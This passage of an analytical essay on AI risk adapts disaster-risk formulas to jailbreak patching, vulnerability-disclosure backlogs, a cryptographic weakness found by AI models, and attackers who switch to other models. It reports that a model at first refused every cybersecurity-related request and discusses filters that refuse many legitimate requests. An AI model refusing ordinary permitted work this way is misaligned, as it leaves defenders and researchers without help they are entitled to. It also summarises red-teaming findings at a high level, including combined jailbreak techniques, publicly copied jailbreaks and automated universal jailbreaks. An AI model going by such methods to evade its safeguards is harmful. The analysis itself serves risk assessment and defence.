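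The number of patches is therefore a poor measure of the vulnerability that remains. Nobody knows how many ways around a model's safeguards exist. Joint tests by the UK institute, OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of weaknesses in defences against biological misuse, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. Dozens of repairs would be a large share of 50 weaknesses but a tiny share of 50,000. A growing count might mean that the model is getting safer, that testers are searching harder or that the safeguards were bad in the first place.

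The number could be so large partly because attackers can combine techniques. Twenty basic techniques form 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, and a filter that recognises each technique by itself may miss some of the combinations. FAR.AI's technical report recommends that developers defend against combinations of common attacks and build several layers of safeguards. According to FAR.AI's introduction to the leaderboard, every weakness it found belonged to a known class that other developers already defend against. Developers could therefore remove at least some of the remaining vulnerability by adopting existing defences.

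Two teams searching separately could roughly estimate how many weaknesses remain. If each finds 20 and 10 are on both lists, the usual estimate is 40 in total (20 × 20 ÷ 10). If only one is on both lists, the estimate is 400. This method assumes that all weaknesses are equally easy to find, but both teams will tend to find the easy ones, so the true number is probably higher.

Measuring effort avoids the problem of counting. The hours an expert needs to find another jailbreak after the developer has fixed the last one directly describe the current state of the defence, but they also depend on the testers' skill and tools. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so a measurement made before such a tool exists may soon be out of date.

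The term "vulnerability reduction" fits a filter that blocks a whole subject better than it fits a patch for one attack, because the filter can lower the success rate of methods nobody has thought of yet. The term can also fit rapid repair when the repair generalises well. It isn't very informative when applied to a fix that blocks one wording but leaves close variants working.

### Does a higher price keep people out?

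Defenders of patching can reply that a safeguard can be useful without being unbreakable. If each repair makes the next jailbreak take longer to find, people with little skill, time or money may give up. The institute's 40-fold increase is evidence that sustained work can make jailbreaks harder to find, and it expects a novice to need far longer than the seven hours its expert spent. Cunningham and colleagues point out that some jailbreaks also make the model less capable. Under two attacks that broke up and disguised the text, a model's score on a hard science exam fell from 74 per cent to 49 and 32 per cent. Such a model would be a poor guide for an attacker who can't tell good advice from bad.

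Novices rarely have to discover a jailbreak themselves, though, because they can copy one. FAR.AI found that some parts of its successful attacks were available on public forums and code repositories, where a person could find them in about 15 minutes. While a published jailbreak works, a novice only has to search for it. Once the developer patches it, the novice has to discover another or wait for someone else to publish one. Patching published attacks quickly may therefore hinder novices more than spending the same effort on obscure ones.

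How high the price must be depends on what attackers can afford. The example safety case defines a novice as someone with less than $30,000 available, so FAR.AI's threshold of $14,000 alone would not put the best-defended models out of every novice's reach. The $14,000 figure is for a low-effort attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, which most novices would have to build or buy. FAR.AI reports that experts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models.

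## What can be done for the people and systems that would be harmed?

Making a model harder to jailbreak does not protect a hospital from an attacker who can still jailbreak it, or who can use an open-weight model that no longer refuses anything. The damage then depends on which of the hospital's machines the attacker can reach, how old their software is, and whether staff can treat patients while the computers are down. On the society-level reading, these are exposure, vulnerability and coping capacity as disaster researchers meant the terms.

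Disaster researchers have argued since the 1970s that losses depend on social conditions as well as on the natural event. In *Taking the Naturalness out of Natural Disasters* (1976), O'Keefe, Westgate and Wisner pointed out that large disasters had become more frequent without any known matching change in climate or geology. They attributed the increase to growing vulnerability, above all in poor countries, and wanted governments to plan for it.

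Britain's National Cyber Security Centre applies similar reasoning to computers in *Cyber chief*, its warning about AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The centre blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations open to AI that finds and exploits longstanding weaknesses. In disaster terms, years of low spending made the organisations vulnerable before any attacker had the tools to take advantage.

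### What each measure changes

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework for protecting the people and systems that would be harmed. It starts from a chain of events in which a developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, somebody uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Most AI safeguards act on the first two steps. Bernardi and colleagues expect this to become harder as a model with a given capability becomes cheaper to build and more developers can afford it.

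Three kinds of safeguard act on the later links in the chain of events leading to harm. Avoidance makes a harmful use less likely, defence stops the use from causing harm, and remedy limits the damage once harm has begun. For an attack on a hospital, a credible threat of prosecution is avoidance, repaired software is defence, and working backups are a remedy. Society adapts by repeatedly assessing the risks, choosing responses and carrying them out. In this framework, resilience is the ability to keep doing this.

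| Measure | What it changes | Main society-level factor | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing software | A known attack stops working | Vulnerability | Programmers, then everyone who runs the software |
| Replacing weak cryptography | Intercepted messages stay unreadable | Vulnerability | Every organisation that uses it |
| Screening DNA synthesis orders | Fewer plans become biological weapons | Hazard | Companies that make DNA |
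| Disease surveillance | Health services learn of an outbreak sooner | Coping capacity | Public health agencies |
| Vaccines | Infection does less damage | Vulnerability | Manufacturers, health services and the public |
| Incident response | Services come back sooner | Coping capacity | The victim and outside specialists |

Bernardi and colleagues' framework and the three factors can classify the same measure differently. The framework treats DNA screening as a defence, because it acts after somebody has used AI to plan an attack, whereas the society-level reading of the three factors puts it under hazard. Screening also depends on wide participation, since one supplier that skips the checks can undo the work of the rest.

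Disease surveillance helps only if somebody acts on the warning, but the gain can be large. If cases double every four days, noticing an outbreak 12 days sooner means an eighth as many cases when the response begins. Vaccines are powerful against the diseases they cover, but a stockpile against one virus may be useless against another, so the time needed to design and make a new vaccine matters as well as the size of the stockpile.

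### Finding flaws is now the easy part

Software repair has the most detailed public record of any of these measures in 2026. Anthropic uses its models to search open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. On its vulnerability disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for the year to 2 November:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
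| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Six security firms try to reproduce the flaws and judge how serious they are. Anthropic calls this human review the limiting step. It sends other findings straight to the maintainers, some of whom have asked for unchecked results.

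Repair takes longer still. On 22 May the dashboard showed 1,596 reports and 97 patches. Over the next five months or so, Anthropic sent nearly 650 reports a month while maintainers released about 100 patches a month. The share of reported flaws with a patch rose from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number still unpatched also rose, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* acknowledges that maintainers are receiving more reports than before, and says the company's staff consider this workload when deciding whom to contact.

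VulnCheck, a security company that tracks software flaws, gave a harsher assessment. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's detailed ledger, 15 more than in early September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings in between. About 1,650 entries were duplicates. VulnCheck compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, but nobody has yet reported almost 33,000 of those findings to a maintainer. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), from a German AI news site, accepts part of the criticism but argues that another part misreads Anthropic's figures. It also notes that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly patch in their own products.

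VulnCheck's evidence about the burden on maintainers is harder to dismiss. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service. They decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and rated the other six as low in severity. Anthropic's figure, that outside firms confirm 94 per cent of the findings they review, includes duplicates and real bugs that a maintainer will never fix, so it is a poor guide to how many reports will lead to a useful repair.

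Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that few of the flaws are useful to attackers, but timely repairs would have produced the same result.

Organisations with paid security staff can handle far more reports. After discussing a few checked findings, a Mozilla researcher encouraged Anthropic to send the rest in bulk. Anthropic submitted 112 reports, and Mozilla fixed most of the issues in one version of Firefox. A volunteer who maintains a small library in the evenings cannot handle that many reports, even if thousands of companies depend on it.

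Attackers can also learn from a released patch where the flaw was. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such clues into working attacks. Maintainers have traditionally agreed to keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready. If Madhavapeddy is right, this secrecy now gives defenders less time, and a hospital that installs updates once a year may be in more danger just after a fix is released than before.

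When repairs come too late, victims depend on incident response. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described a surge of critical flaw disclosures that some people called "Black October", and cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that emergency responders were under strain. Lambert took the strain as a sign that the system was working, because more people were joining the repair effort. The strain also shows that outside help may be unavailable when many victims need it at once. A hospital may have a contract with a good response firm, but if 50 other victims of the same flaw have one too, the firm cannot send staff to all of them in the same week.

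### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The vulnerability is in the underlying mathematics and is as old as the methods themselves, but nobody knew how to exploit it until 2026.

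The companies had told the US government first, and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms in current use. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

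The remedy already existed for another reason. Governments have been preparing to move to "post-quantum" cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. The new US standards rest on different mathematics and don't share these weaknesses. Each of the companies' steps can be sorted on the society-level reading:

| Step | Main factor it lowers | What would end its effect |
|---|---|---|
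| Keeping the findings and methods secret | Hazard | Somebody else finds the same weaknesses |
| Tightening security around the most capable models | Hazard | A theft, or a rival model with the same skill |
| Adding safeguards so that models don't help develop new attacks | Hazard | A jailbreak, or a comparable model without safeguards |
| Warning the government, and later the public | Coping capacity | Organisations fail to use the time |
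| Moving their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027 instead of several years later | Vulnerability | A weakness in the newer standards |

Secrecy will probably stop working first. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that a third with similar models could do the same. The companies also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Secrecy may work for longer against criminals than against foreign intelligence services, which have the most use for other people's secrets.

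Moving to new standards should protect systems for longer, though each organisation that moves protects only its own. In a joint statement on 2 December, ONCD, NSA and CISA, the three US agencies that lead on cybersecurity, asked industry and government to upgrade quickly. An executive order had already brought the deadline for federal agencies forward from 2035 to 2030 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Britain wants its highest-priority systems to move by the end of 2030. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 per cent of UK internet traffic, and that people whose devices update automatically will get it without doing anything.

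The rest will be harder. The National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of sensitive US systems to list the cryptography they use and decide what to do about equipment that nobody can update. It also warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later, according to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A security executive quoted by Otto expects critical infrastructure and other organisations short of money and staff to have the most difficulty. The executive's company, Keyfactor, sells cryptography management products, but the point matches the NCSC's complaint about cheap technology.

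Migration also can't protect messages that somebody has already intercepted. DiMolfetta reports the NSA's view that adversaries are collecting encrypted communications now, presumably to read them once they can. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a rule for this problem in the context of quantum computers. Some secrets will come out too early if:

S + M > T

S is the number of years the data must stay secret, M is the number of years until the organisation has migrated, and T is the number of years until an attacker can break the old method. Suppose patient records must stay secret for 20 years, a hospital takes four years to migrate, and an attacker will be able to break the old encryption ten years from now. Records that the hospital sends just before it migrates should stay secret until year 24, but an attacker who has copied them can read them from year 10. Migrating in one year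 instead of four would protect three years' worth of records. Nothing the hospital installs would protect records that an attacker has already copied.

There are also some doubts about the new standards. A few days before the joint announcement, Anthropic published research on the mathematics behind two of them. Otto reports that the company found no practical way to break them but was somewhat less confident in them over the long run. Otto's article linked this research to the NSA's warning, but Anthropic and OpenAI later said the two were unrelated.

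For this reason, the ability to replace cryptography easily may be the most durable measure. The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* recommends building this ability into the migration. An organisation that knows where it uses each cryptographic method, and can change one without rebuilding the whole system, will cope better with the next weakness in any of them. This ability is mostly a form of coping capacity.

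Secrecy also made migration harder to plan. Because neither the companies nor the governments named the affected algorithms, a hospital with 30 systems could not tell which to upgrade first. Naming the algorithms would have helped the hospital, but it would also have helped attackers choose targets. A step that reduces the hazard can therefore slow efforts to reduce vulnerability.

### When attackers and defenders need the same capability

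The cryptographic case raises the same problem as removing cybersecurity knowledge from a model. The ability to find weaknesses increases both the hazard from attackers and the coping capacity of defenders.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an example from July, in which Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers. No production system was affected, so the attack served as a warning to anyone considering HAWK. A safeguard that stops a model from attacking cryptography would also have stopped this test. The companies continue such work in their own laboratories, but university researchers who rely on the public models may lose the models' help with it.

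In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation and are unlikely to rely on closed models where developers watch for misuse. They can use open-weight models instead. Defenders are more numerous, have more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. Saxe wants developers to offer strong cyber capabilities widely in closed models and to monitor their use.

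Whether a restriction helps overall depends on two changes. Suppose it cuts the number of attempted attacks by a share a, but slower repairs raise the success rate of the remaining attempts by a share b. If exposure and the damage per successful attack stay the same, the risk is unchanged when:

(1 − a) × (1 + b) = 1

In an invented example, attackers make 100 attempts a year and 20 succeed. A restriction prevents 20 attempts, but if delayed repairs allow a quarter of the other 80 to succeed, there are still 20 successful attacks. If most attackers switch to an open-weight model, so that the restriction prevents only five attempts, a rise in the success rate from 20 to just over 21 per cent is enough to cancel the benefit.

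Saxe's argument is strongest for experienced attackers, who have the skill to use other tools, and weaker for novices, who may gain a great deal from an easy-to-use closed model. It also assumes that defenders will quickly turn the capability into repairs. Saxe recognises this, saying that what matters is who adopts the capability, how, and how fast. The backlog on Anthropic's dashboard suggests that many open-source maintainers can't make repairs quickly. A maintainer with 200 unread reports would lose little for now without a tool that finds more flaws, but much more without help checking those reports and writing and testing repairs.

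A restriction that distinguishes between these tasks should therefore do less harm than one that blocks the whole subject. Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* notes criticism that Claude Fable 5 at first refused every request related to cybersecurity and sent users to less capable models. A programmer trying to repair a flaw would have met the same refusal as a criminal trying to exploit it. The distinction has limits, because an engineer often has to reproduce an attack to confirm that a repair works.

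In an open letter in August, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies urged organisations to use the "defenders' window" to fix weaknesses that had built up over years. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that the companies also expected AI-assisted attacks to become more numerous and complicated in the coming months. The companies sell the tools they want defenders to use, but the repair figures support their sense of urgency.

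### Harm from the safeguards themselves

Governments can take capabilities away from defenders too. In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively barred people who were not US nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) reported objections from security specialists, and *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) also described the risk to defenders. Fable 5 was back by 1 July, so the ban probably had little lasting effect on software repairs. A year-long ban could have left defenders abroad well behind, including those who maintain software that American hospitals use.

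In their guidance for the IPCC, Reisinger and colleagues separate the risks that responses create from the hazard, exposure and vulnerability scheme. But the three factors describe some of the harm that AI safeguards cause. For example, if a ban delays repairs, society becomes more vulnerable to attack, and an analyst can record that change in the formula.

Other harm needs no attacker. A screening error may hold up a DNA order for vaccine research, or a filter may refuse a biologist's ordinary question. A volunteer may spend a weekend on reports that turn out to be wrong and then give up the project. These losses would remain even if nobody ever attempted misuse, whereas the multiplication gives zero whenever the hazard is zero. An honest account therefore has to add them separately:

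Total expected harm = (Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability) + Harm from the safeguards

The extra term matters most for safeguards that affect many people to stop a few. A filter that refuses 500 legitimate requests for every harmful one it blocks may still be worth having if the harmful request concerns a biological weapon, but it is much harder to justify if the request concerns a minor fraud. An analyst who multiplies only hazard, exposure and vulnerability will count the blocked request in both cases but miss the 500 refusals.

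### Who is vulnerable, and who is responsible?

People harmed by an attack often have little control over the AI systems that make it easier. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 AI experts. They used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings and reasons, see what the others wrote, and can then revise their answers. The experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the analysis.

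The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks at 21 per cent over five years if organisations and governments added no AI-specific measures. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With affordable, practical measures, they still put the chance above 10 per cent. Saeri and colleagues caution that these figures summarise expert beliefs, not observed frequencies.

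The survey summarized in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* divided vulnerability into exposure and sensitivity. Exposure was the extent to which an actor's people, operations and assets "interact with or are dependent on AI systems". Sensitivity was how much harm the actor would suffer, directly or indirectly, if the hazard occurred. INFORM's developers instead merged exposure with hazard, so vulnerability scores from the two sources are not comparable.

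The definition of exposure also fits malfunctions better than misuse. A bank that uses AI to approve loans is exposed to that system's errors. A water company that uses no AI would have low exposure by this definition, yet a criminal could use AI to hack its pumps. The sensitivity component may correct for this, since it includes harm from any source, but experts who took the wording literally could have rated such organisations as less vulnerable than they are. Across most risks, the experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors, and gave lower ratings to sectors that use less AI, including agriculture and manufacturing.

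Responsibility consisted of an obligation to act, the skills and resources to do so, and a part in causing the harm. The experts judged AI users and the wider public to be the most vulnerable, but assigned most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The project's summary compares this with aviation and medicines, where passengers and patients bear much of the danger while manufacturers and regulators are expected to prevent it. Mandatory standards, enforcement and liability give the responsible parties in those industries a reason to act. The researchers found that such arrangements were new or missing in AI.

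Closing this gap is more complicated for society's defences than for a model's own safeguards. A developer can retrain a filter on its own, but it cannot make a maintainer accept a repair or a hospital install one. A regulator could require the developer to do its part and the hospital to keep its software up to date, but a hospital without the staff or money for updates would still need somebody to provide them.

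## What happens to the formula when the attacker adapts?

In 2016, the UN General Assembly defined hazards to include harmful human activity but not armed conflict and related social instability, which it described as subject to international humanitarian law and national legislation. Later UN work is broader. *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025), a catalogue from the UN's disaster-risk office and the International Science Council, covers malicious software, data breaches and denial-of-service attacks. PreventionWeb's *Conflict* (2025), a page from the same catalogue, adds civil unrest and wars between and within states.

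UN terminology therefore no longer excludes deliberate harm from the formula. The harder question is whether the arithmetic still works when an attacker can watch what the defender does and change plans. Hendrycks and Mazeika define a "threat" as a hazard with intent to exploit a vulnerability, but the term in their formula is "hazard".

### An earthquake does not choose its target

An earthquake shakes strong and weak buildings alike, so reinforcing one building doesn't make the one next door more likely to be shaken. But an attacker looking for the weakest building may respond to the reinforcement by targeting the one next door instead.

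Suppose a cyberattacker targets one of ten hospitals each year. The attack has a 50 per cent chance of success, and a successful attack costs the hospital $10 million, so the average yearly loss is $5 million. Nine of the hospitals then improve their security and cut the chance of success to 10 per cent. If the attacker picks a hospital at random, the average yearly loss falls to $1.4 million. If the attacker looks for the easiest target, they attack the hospital that made no improvements, and the average yearly loss is still $5 million.

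The nine hospitals are less vulnerable, but their improvements have raised the hazard at the last one. It now faces an attack every year, so it is wrong to keep assuming that it has a one-in-ten chance of being the target. Once the last hospital is equally well protected, the loss drops to $1 million however the attacker chooses a target.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Terrorism analysts met this problem well before AI safety writers did. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government merged 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security, which then had to compare very different dangers. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, recount that the country's national laboratories proposed probabilistic risk assessment, a method that engineers had developed for accidents at nuclear reactors. In its simplest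 form, the method multiplies three quantities:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss of life or money if it succeeds. CISA's *Risk Analysis and Management for Critical Asset Protection (RAMCAP)* describes a 2006 method for infrastructure owners that uses these terms.

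These terms only partly match the ones disaster researchers use. Threat replaces the hazard's frequency. Vulnerability here means the chance that an attack gets through, which is close to what security engineers mean by a weakness in a system. Consequence covers much of what disaster researchers divide between exposure and vulnerability, including how many people are within reach and how badly they would suffer.

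Doubts about using a reactor method for deliberate attacks date back to the method's beginnings. The original reactor study assumed that failures were basically random. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) quotes Rasmussen's 1976 warning that this assumption is "surely not valid" for deliberate human action.

The council's committee accepted the multiplication for natural hazards. Analysts had used it since the nineteenth century, when they forecast flood risks on the Thames. The department's models for floods, hurricanes and earthquakes were close to the state of the art. For terrorism, the committee accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a way to break risk into parts, but judged the product "not an adequate calculation tool". The three factors usually depend on one another, so a choice that changes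 one can change the others.

### Where the multiplication goes wrong

Cox (2008) had already set out several objections to the product in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*. Invented examples make them easier to follow.

One objection is that the factors tend to rise and fall together. Suppose an analyst doesn't know whether a plant is well or badly guarded and considers both equally likely. If it is well guarded, there is a 10 per cent chance of an attack in a year and a 10 per cent chance that an attack succeeds. If it is badly guarded, attackers hear about it, and the figures are 50 and 90 per cent. Multiplying the average threat (30 per cent) by the average vulnerability (50 per cent) gives a 15 per cent chance of a successful attack. The correct figure is 23 per cent, because attacks are more likely when the plant is badly guarded.

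Cox also objected that risks estimated with the formula cannot simply be added together. Two substations may supply the same hospital, so that losing only one causes no blackout. An analyst who examines each substation separately finds that losing it would have almost no consequence, so the two risks add up to very little. But an attacker who destroys both cuts off the hospital's power. Brown and Cox make a similar point about the power grid, arguing that analysts cannot answer the important question of whether an attack could lead to a blackout by studying one component at a time.

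Risk scores are also a poor guide to spending. Suppose one port has an expected loss of $10 million a year that no affordable measure can cut by more than 5 per cent, and another has an expected loss of $4 million a year that a new fence would halve. The first port has the higher score, but the same money would save at most $0.5 million a year at the first port and $2 million a year at the second.

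The last objection is that the numbers are subjective and ambiguous. Brown and Cox illustrate this with an attacker's patience. A break-in at a building might have a 10 per cent chance of success on most days and a 90 per cent chance on the one day in ten when a guard is missing. The building's vulnerability is then 18 per cent against an attacker who comes on a random day and 90 per cent against one who waits for the guard to be missing. The building is the same in both cases, so an inspector cannot work out its "vulnerability" from the building alone.

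An estimate can become wrong because the attacker reads it. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who sees the defender's ranking of five possible attacks. The attacker avoids the top two, expecting the defender to be ready for them, and the bottom two, which seem too unlikely to work, and so is certain to choose the one in the middle. Another attacker, unsure what will work, might trust the defender's analysis and attempt whichever attack it ranks as most likely to succeed. Any ranking, even a random one, would then seem correct.

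### An attacker who does some research

Keeping the analysis secret does not solve the problem, as Brown and Cox show in their main example. An attacker can afford one of two plans. Both sides know that plan A has a 30 per cent chance of success and plan B a 60 per cent chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender has enough money either to prepare heavily for one plan, which would cut its deaths to 100,000, or to prepare lightly for both, which would cut the deaths from either to 200,000. The attacker wants only to succeed, so it picks the plan more likely to work.

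With these figures, the attacker chooses B. The defender should put everything into B, because that saves 540,000 expected lives (0.6 × 900,000), while preparing lightly for both saves 480,000 (0.6 × 800,000).

Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 60 per cent chance that the answer is yes, in which case the attacker carries out B and succeeds. There is a 40 per cent chance that the answer is no, and the attacker turns to A, which still has only a 30 per cent chance. Preparing for B alone still saves 540,000 expected lives. Preparing lightly for both now saves:

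(0.6 × 800,000) + (0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000) = 576,000

The better choice has changed, even though the defender has learned nothing new and still gives each plan the same odds. Brown and Cox mention another case, in which the attacker can investigate both plans, carries out A if both would work, and does not attack if neither would. The table gives the expected lives saved in all three cases.

| Defender's choice | Attacker learns nothing useful | Attacker learns whether B will work | Attacker learns about both plans |
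|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare heavily for A | 0 | 108,000 | 270,000 |
| Prepare heavily for B | 540,000 | 540,000 | 378,000 |
| Prepare lightly for both | 480,000 | 576,000 | 576,000 |

The example depends on the strong assumptions that both sides start with the same odds, that the attacker's research is perfectly accurate, and that the attacker cares about success but not about the number of deaths. The last assumption matters a great deal because the defences reduce deaths without changing the chance of success, so this attacker ignores them. An attacker who wanted to kill as many people as possible, and could see the defences, would respond to heavy preparation for B by switching to A, even without research. Expected deaths would then be 300,000, compared with 120,000 if the defender had prepared lightly for both.

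Brown and Cox do not show that splitting a defence is always better. If research can only change B's chance of success from 60 per cent to 80 or 40, and A's from 30 per cent to 35 or 25, the attacker will choose B whatever the research finds, so the defender should prepare for B. Even when the attacker can do perfect research on B, the defender may not know this. Splitting then saves more lives on average only if the defender thinks there is at least a 62.5 per cent chance that the attacker can do such research.

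An attacker who can investigate both plans wastes fewer attempts and has a 72 per cent chance of a successful attack, compared with 60 per cent for an attacker who learns nothing. The paper calls this the case with the lowest risk because the attacker sometimes gives up. That is true of the number of attacks, since there is a 28 per cent chance that none takes place, but not of the chance of a successful attack.

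### What can the formula's defenders keep?

*Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) made the strongest defence of the probabilistic method. It responded to an earlier National Research Council committee, which had advised the Department of Homeland Security to model terrorists as intelligent adversaries who make the best choice at every step. Ezell and colleagues called the product a useful "first-order indicator". They agreed that attackers adapt, and proposed estimating the probabilities for current defences and re-estimating them whenever the defences change. For example, equipment that protects airliners from shoulder-fired missiles may deter terrorists from trying such an attack, so an analyst who adds the equipment should also lower the threat estimate.

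They also argued that numbers are clearer than words. In 1951 US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had in mind odds of 65 to 35, but the State Department took the phrase to mean much lower odds. The colleagues who had agreed to the wording gave Kent odds ranging from 80 to 20 in favour of an attack to 80 to 20 against.

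Much of this defence holds up. The figure of 576,000 lives in Brown and Cox's example is a sum of products of probabilities, so an analyst who knew about the attacker's research could get it from the formula. Multiplying gives a wrong answer only when the inputs ignore how the attacker decides. The 2010 council committee similarly conceded that probabilities which capture the links between the factors can in principle still be multiplied.

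But an analyst needs a model of the attacker's decisions to get those inputs, and the formula doesn't contain one. *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011), a reply to a letter from Ezell, adds that analysts cannot account for knowledge that the attacker has and they lack. Ezell and colleagues had argued that estimating an attack's probability from current knowledge is not fundamentally different from estimating a flood's. The two differ in at least one way, because an attacker can read the estimate and study the defenses.

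Ezell had also complained that toy examples don't show whether the critics' own methods would work on problems of realistic size. Brown and Cox correctly answered that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. Such a counterexample proves that the formula can mislead, but it is little evidence of how often the formula has misled anyone in practice. Ezell and colleagues concluded that no single model covers all of terrorism risk and that decision-makers should use several. That advice still holds despite the criticism, as long as at least one of the models accounts for the attacker's reactions.

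Hendrycks and Mazeika have an easier answer, since they wrote that their multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction". Their formula therefore can't be refuted with arithmetic, but it also can't be used to calculate risk, or even to predict whether risk will rise or fall if an attacker's response changes the other factors. They can still use it only as a list of things to look at.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) applies threat, vulnerability and consequence directly to AI. Threat includes attackers' intentions and capabilities, and vulnerability includes weaknesses in institutions as well as technical systems. AI could increase all three factors at once. The report acknowledges the criticism of the formula, citing Cox and the National Research Council. It warns that attackers adapt and that weaknesses shift in response to defences, and it calls the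 formula a heuristic and "not a literal equation". It also says that threat and vulnerability may become hard to separate if AI systems become highly autonomous, because a poorly overseen system could itself become a threat.

The federation advises policymakers to work out which of the three factors is easiest to change in each situation. This is sensible for polio, one of its examples, because a virus can evolve but cannot plan around a vaccination programme. The advice is riskier when the threat comes from people, because the weakness that is easiest to fix may also be the one attackers can most easily do without.

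### When attackers move to another model

Attackers who cannot use one AI model can try another. The gain from strengthening a model therefore depends on what the people it turns away do next. Suppose an attack succeeds 50 per cent of the time with help from the most useful model, 40 per cent of the time with help from the runner-up, and 10 per cent of the time without AI. If the most useful model becomes impossible to misuse, the success rate falls by:

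(1 − d) × (S₁ − S₀) + d × (S₁ − S₂)

Here S₁ is the success rate with the best model, S₂ the rate with the runner-up and S₀ the rate with no AI. The share of attackers who switch to the runner-up is d, and the rest carry on without AI. If nobody switches, the success rate falls by 40 percentage points. If 60 per cent switch, it falls by 22 points, and if all of them switch, it falls by 10 points.

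On the model-level reading, the runner-up's developer now faces a greater hazard even though it has changed nothing, because more people are trying to misuse its model. Neither developer can work out its own hazard, exposure and vulnerability without knowing what the other has done.

Safeguards on different models also combine differently from flood defences. In the flood-plain town, each measure saved less money once another was in place. When attackers switch freely between models, a safeguard can achieve more once another is in place. In this example, protecting only the second-best model achieves nothing because nobody was using it, protecting only the best model lowers the success rate by 10 percentage points, and protecting both lowers it by 40. Two developers who each tested their safeguards alone would badly underestimate the combined effect. An open-weight model of similar ability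 could undo the work of both, though it might arrive some months later.

According to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), attackers routinely devise new attacks that draw harmful behaviour out of new models, and a single study recorded more than 60,000 successful attacks. These findings do not show how many attackers move from a well-defended model to a weaker one, and a developer that refuses a request or closes an account seldom learns where the user went. Attackers do have an incentive to switch, since FAR.AI found some leading models far cheaper to jailbreak than others.

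Criminologists call this behaviour displacement. When the police or property owners make a crime harder in one place, offenders may move to another street, pick another target or change their methods. Research has often found that displacement is partial. Some offenders give up, perhaps because they acted on an easy opportunity, know only one area well or don't think another target is worth the effort. A defender should therefore not assume that d is either 0 or 1.

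These findings may not carry over to AI unchanged. A burglar who moves to another district has to learn its streets, whereas a person refused by one chatbot can paste the same request into another within seconds. That suggests more displacement between models than between neighbourhoods. But if only one or two models are good enough for a very difficult task, the attacker may have no equally useful alternative.

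Moving attackers elsewhere can make matters worse. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, the defender has records of two types of past attack and can strengthen the defences against only one of them.

| Attackers | Type A: successes out of attempts | Type B: successes out of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
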